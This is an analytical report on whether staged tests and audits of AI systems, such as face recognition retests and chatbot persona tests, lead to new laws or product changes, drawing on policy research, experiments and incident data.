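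Deborah Raji, who ran the Gender Shades retest with Buolamwini, proposed with colleagues in 2022 that an oversight body should accredit outside auditors and help them get access. Companies could trust accredited auditors to protect users' privacy, which would make it easier to give them the logs needed to measure how common failures are. But whoever controls accreditation can exclude critics, and the disputes above suggest that officials might. Accreditation would work best if it gave auditors extra access but wasn't required for testing public products.

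In 2025 Longpre and another group proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, company programmes to receive the reports, and a shared centre to pass them on to every affected company. The proposal would extend the coordinated disclosure that the Gender Shades researchers arranged for themselves. A shared centre would be especially useful for jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. So far only partial versions of this system exist for AI, mostly run by individual companies.

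Researcher access to data is further along, at least in Europe. The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, under detailed rules that took effect on 29 October 2025. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and study risks to the EU, so most newspapers don't qualify. A chatbot is covered only if it is part of a designated service, as Grok is on X, or is designated itself.

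The same law gives qualifying researchers a right to public data, and on 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included obstructing this access. X's terms had banned scraping by researchers entitled to the data. A European researcher can therefore have a legal right to do roughly what X sued the Center for doing in California. American testers have no equivalent federal right, so a reporter who poses as a 13-year-old on a chatbot depends on free-speech defences and on the company's reluctance to sue.

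## Studies of whether staged tests change law

Testers who risk a lawsuit usually hope to change a law or a product, and several laws have followed tests. This is weak evidence that the tests influenced the laws, because campaigners tend to release tests when a bill is already under consideration. The ACLU tested face recognition on California's legislators three months after the Assembly passed the body camera ban. The tests with fictional teenagers came out in the same year as leaked company rules, lawsuits and news of real deaths.

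Bills supported by staged tests may pass more often because campaigners choose bills that were already likely to pass. If, to use made-up numbers, the bills they choose had a 40% chance of passing without a test and other bills had a 10% chance, bills with tests would pass four times as often as the rest even if no legislator read a test. Lists of successes also make tests look more effective than they are, since few people keep track of tests that didn't lead to a law.

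A randomized study could show whether staged tests change law. A group that had run tests involving lawmakers in 20 states could publish the results in ten of them, chosen at random, and compare what happened to similar bills in both sets of states a year later. No published study appears to have done this, and campaigners have little reason to withhold favorable results in ten states. The available research covers how issues reach legislators, which messages they open, and what happened after audits and real incidents.

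### Policy windows and focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that three largely independent streams feed into policy: problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists develop, and politics. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), the politics stream includes elections, lobbying and shifts in public mood, and an issue reaches the agenda when the streams meet during a brief "policy window".

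A staged test belongs mainly to what Kingdon calls the problem stream. It can't supply a workable bill or a majority, so on his account it should matter most when both are nearly in place. But that is also when its effect is hardest to separate from other influences.

Kingdon also coined the term "focusing event" for something that suddenly draws attention to a problem. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most of them changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. The events could also mobilise interest groups, which often tried to widen the issue or contain it. Amazon's argument that the ACLU had used the wrong threshold was an attempt to contain the issue.

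*Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia entry, describes focusing events as sudden, rare and harmful. Staged tests don't fully fit this description, because they usually harm nobody and testers can repeat them and choose when to run them. The suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots fit it much better. If Birkland's findings carry over to AI, real cases should do more than tests to create an opportunity for a new law, and tests should mostly give an example to people who are already pushing for one.

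Attention also doesn't guarantee a good law. In a later paper, Birkland questioned his earlier suggestion that focusing events lead policymakers to learn about the "real" problem. *Looking through a policy window*, an analysis of 63 US federal documents on AI strategy from 2016 to 2020, found that advocates of AI ethics had been very successful at getting their concerns discussed, but that the government largely added those concerns to a traditional strategy built around economic and geopolitical goals.

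### Stories against statistics

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested whether stories about AI policy engage legislators more than expert information does. With an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, choosing at random whether each email contained a story, expert information or only background on the think tank. They measured engagement by clicks on links and by webinar registrations and attendance. Compared with the background email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%.

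Those are relative increases. If one office in ten had responded to the background email, the response rates would be 12.8% for expert information and 13.4% for stories. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, so both probably helped about equally. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that one of the stories was about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams. The experiment therefore included a vivid face recognition failure, although it was real rather than staged.

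Offices in states that hadn't yet legislated on AI were more responsive, and stories about ethics did as well as stories about economic competition, whatever the legislator's party. But the emails went out in late 2021, and a message that worked on both parties then may not work now. *How new issues become polarized*, a survey of 129 state legislators, notes that early American AI policymaking looked bipartisan and raises the question of whether that will last.

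Experiments on other subjects give mixed results:

| Experiment | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Penn State, five trials on substance use | 5,946 to 11,212 emails per trial | The sender's own story raised clicks; someone else's didn't, and sometimes lowered them |
| Northwest Territories, Canada, on gender and policy | 263 policymakers and advisers | 3.0% attended a briefing after an invitation with stories, 7.7% after one without |
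| US local government, on zoning and obesity | 331 elected officials | No significant difference between briefs with stories and briefs with data |

The Canadian result, in *Nudging policymakers on gendered impacts of policy* (Bochon, Dean and colleagues, 2023), is a difference of four people against ten, which chance would produce about one time in eleven. It is a reason to doubt that stories reliably help, but it does not prove that they backfire. In the American trial, reported in *Effectively communicating with local policymakers* (Dodson, Parks and colleagues, 2024), 92% of the officials considered local data important in choosing what to work on, which supports the ACLU's decision to test California's own legislators. But only 331 of the 7,950 officials invited finished the survey, and they may well be more interested in evidence than the rest.

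The Penn State trials are the most relevant to how testers present their work. *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (Brennen, 2025) quotes the lead researcher's guess that telling someone else's story can seem inauthentic. If so, the picture of herself that Laura McClure showed in New Zealand's parliament should work better than a conversation with an invented 13-year-old. None of these experiments tried putting the legislators themselves in the story, as the face-matching test did.

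Preferences may also differ within one office. *Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers*, a systematic review, describes a study in which staff preferred to use story-based briefs and legislators preferred statistical ones. A tester who publishes a transcript and a failure rate would satisfy both groups.

### Why the press matters

Most testers seek news coverage, and there is decent evidence that it gets politicians' attention. In *How Mass Media Attract Political Elites' Attention*, Sevenans reports a survey experiment with 410 politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians paid more attention to information from the media than to identical information in a personal email. The effect was much the same for government and opposition, and for older and younger politicians. Sevenans suggests that politicians may treat news coverage as a sign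 of what voters care about, or see a chance to use it against rivals.

News stories also increase public discussion. For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, researchers recruited 48 mostly small news outlets and randomly chose when groups of them would publish on agreed subjects. Over the following week, Twitter users wrote 13,166 extra posts about the broad policy area, equal to 62.7% of one normal day's discussion. That increase of about 9% over the week is large for a few small outlets, but it was temporary.

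These experiments are good evidence that publicity changes what politicians notice. However, they measured attention, clicks, attendance and posts, but not votes, and changing the law takes much more than getting a politician's attention.

### The case for journalists' audits

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, examined the outcomes of audits. They compared 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 with audits by journalists, campaign groups, governments, law firms, consultants and companies. They concluded that journalists' audits had the most impact and that only some academic audits led to any accountability. Their examples include a settlement in which the US Justice Department required Facebook to stop using an audience tool for housing ads, and the scrapping of an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that favoured rich, urban patients.

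The ranking is less reliable than it seems. Birhane and colleagues represented journalism with two of its most prominent outlets, ProPublica and The Markup, whose work was likely to have had results. They took evidence of impact from the audit reports and related news stories, and counted outcomes as modest as further media coverage. Newsrooms usually have more reason than academics to record the laws that follow their work. An academic audit may also take years to have an effect, as the researchers acknowledge.

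Many of these audits weren't staged tests either. ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, used the scores of real defendants. The Markup studied Facebook using data that users donated. The survey therefore supports investigative reporting on AI in general, and some of its best examples drew on records that chatbot testers don't have.

The survey is more useful to testers for its advice on design. Birhane and colleagues argue that audits achieve more when they name a target and make a specific demand. They cite the Gender Shades retest, whose lead researcher, Deborah Raji, is also one of the survey's authors. They contrast the retest with an audit that the hiring-software company HireVue commissioned from the consultancy ORCAA. HireVue later announced that it would drop facial analysis, but a privacy group had already complained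 to the FTC, so it is hard to say how much credit the audit deserves. Critics also said the company had misrepresented the audit.

### What staff inside companies say

A test of one company's AI can also affect other companies. For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 people from 13 companies about what had made their employers spend more on responsible AI. All of them brought up publicity, especially the fear of bad press. Six valued having a list of other companies' public failures to show their managers, and one said that pointing to such failures was "the most effective thing".

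That is only one person's ranking. Wang and colleagues also recruited partly through their own networks, so most of the 16 interviewees probably already cared about the subject. But they had seen budget decisions from the inside, and their accounts suggest that looking only for new laws or changes to the tested product would miss part of a test's effect.

Publicity also discouraged openness. One interviewee's company was working on responsible AI but was too scared of criticism to make the work public. If other companies react the same way, harsh coverage of imperfect safeguards could leave outsiders with less information about those safeguards.

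### Real incidents and the demand for law

Real failures offer a comparison with staged ones. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports. The database's editors had tagged reports of "responses" for 48 of them. Most of the tagged reports recorded reactions from victims, legislators and others, or indirect comments from a company. Only five recorded official responses from a developer or deployer.

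Richards and colleagues found that incidents drew responses more often when nobody knew who had built or used the system. These incidents made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of those with responses. Most involved deepfakes. At a New Jersey high school, parents, police, the local council and legislators responded to reports that students had circulated fake nude images of classmates, even though investigators hadn't recovered any of the images.

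Part of the gap may exist because the editors began tagging responses in 2023, as deepfakes were spreading, so older kinds of incident were less likely to be tagged. The database also depends on what English-language media cover and what a few editors have time to submit. It includes at least one staged test, in which NewsGuard signed up to TikTok and recorded what the app recommended.

Even so, the pattern suggests a reason tests that name a company may produce fewer laws than campaigners hope. The company can change its product within days, which can take some of the pressure off legislators. But when nobody can identify the person behind a deepfake, a new law looks like the main remedy left.

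### Ten outcomes compared

The table covers outcomes that followed a staged test, a viral error or a demonstration. "Cited" means that officials, or the company making the change, referred to that event.

| Outcome | Cited? | Already under way? | Other causes | Did it last? | Did it address the failure shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Product:** face software updates after Gender Shades, 2018 | Yes, by IBM and Microsoft | Some updates were due anyway | Routine releases | Yes, at the retest | Largely |
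| **Product:** Amazon's halt on police use, 2020 | Not known | No | Protests, IBM's exit, staff and shareholders | Yes | Partly, for criminal investigations |
| **Product:** Meta's limits on role-play with minors, 2025 | Not known | No | Reported staff warnings | Unclear; leaked rules still allowed romantic chat | Partly |
| **Product:** Google takes Gemma off AI Studio, 2025 | Yes, by a senator | No | Lawsuit over similar errors | Not known | Barely; developers kept the model |
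| **Inquiry:** 28 states' letter to Meta, 2025 | Yes, in 22 of 26 footnotes | No | Reported staff warnings | A single letter | Asked about it |
| **Inquiry:** EU questions to Microsoft, 2024 | Not known | No | Coming European elections | Two requests | Asked about it |
| **Rule:** FCC ruling on AI voices, 2024 | Yes, in a footnote | Yes | State attorneys general, phone scams | Yes | Partly; legal with consent |
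| **Rule:** "woke AI" order, 2025 | Yes, without naming Gemini | Part of a wider campaign | Opposition to diversity programmes | No known repeal | Partly; federal purchases only |
| **Statute:** California's body camera ban, 2019 | Yes, at a hearing | Yes, before the 2019 test | Privacy, bans elsewhere | No, expired in 2023 | Partly; body cameras only |
| **Statute:** California's companion chatbot law, 2025 | Not known | Yes | Teenager's death, mother's campaign | Yes, since January 2026 | Partly; crisis procedures |

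These cases all start from a policy change that happened, so they can't show how often staged tests lead to one. A list of failures would include the ACLU's request for a federal moratorium and Common Sense's vetoed chatbot bill in California.

The ten cases differ most clearly in who had to agree to a change. Google and Meta could act alone, and did so within days or weeks of a complaint or a reporter's questions. Their changes have the most plausible link to a test, because little else had changed in the meantime. These changes are also the easiest to undo quietly, and they don't bind competitors.

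An official can open an inquiry without a majority vote, and a transcript of a staged test is a good reason to do so. Passing a statute does require a majority, and both statutes here had support that didn't depend on a test.

### Harms that are hard to stage

A good staged test needs a failure that appears within minutes, fits on a screen and makes sense without training. Many serious harms have none of these features, such as a liver patient waiting longer because of a formula or a worker slowly losing a skill. If legislators learn about AI mostly from demonstrations, they may write rules for offensive answers and fake voices while slower harms continue.

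There are already signs of this inside companies. One of Wang and colleagues' interviewees said that fairness and privacy got "great traction" but that accountability, transparency and effects on workers were "murkier". California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras had a similar gap, since it didn't cover fixed security cameras, the kind that took the image that led to Robert Williams's arrest.

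*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) notes that news coverage has been shown to shape public opinion, especially on new technologies that people have little experience of. Richards and colleagues add that the press favours surprising or controversial incidents, so it is likely to leave out harms that nobody has yet described clearly.

One proposed remedy is to rank problems by how they spread. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests that governments only monitor types of incident that are rare or have no documented cases, and investigate those that are expanding rapidly or have become common without a remedy. It also recommends tools that flag viral but low-severity cases, a category that would include the AI advice to put glue on pizza.

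Relying on reported incidents has two weaknesses. Some failures, such as help with a biological weapon, deserve action before they first occur, and a jailbreak test may be the only early evidence of them. Harms that nobody reports would also look rare. Similarly, if legislators required proof that a harm was common before acting, companies could block a law by keeping their logs private.

Lawsuits and journalism can also expose hidden harms. In Idaho, the ACLU won a court order stopping algorithm-determined cuts to disability support. Journalists helped end the use of the liver-transplant algorithm through data analysis, interviews and documents. Such work takes longer than a persona test and rarely produces a memorable image, so it depends more on laws that give researchers and courts access to records.
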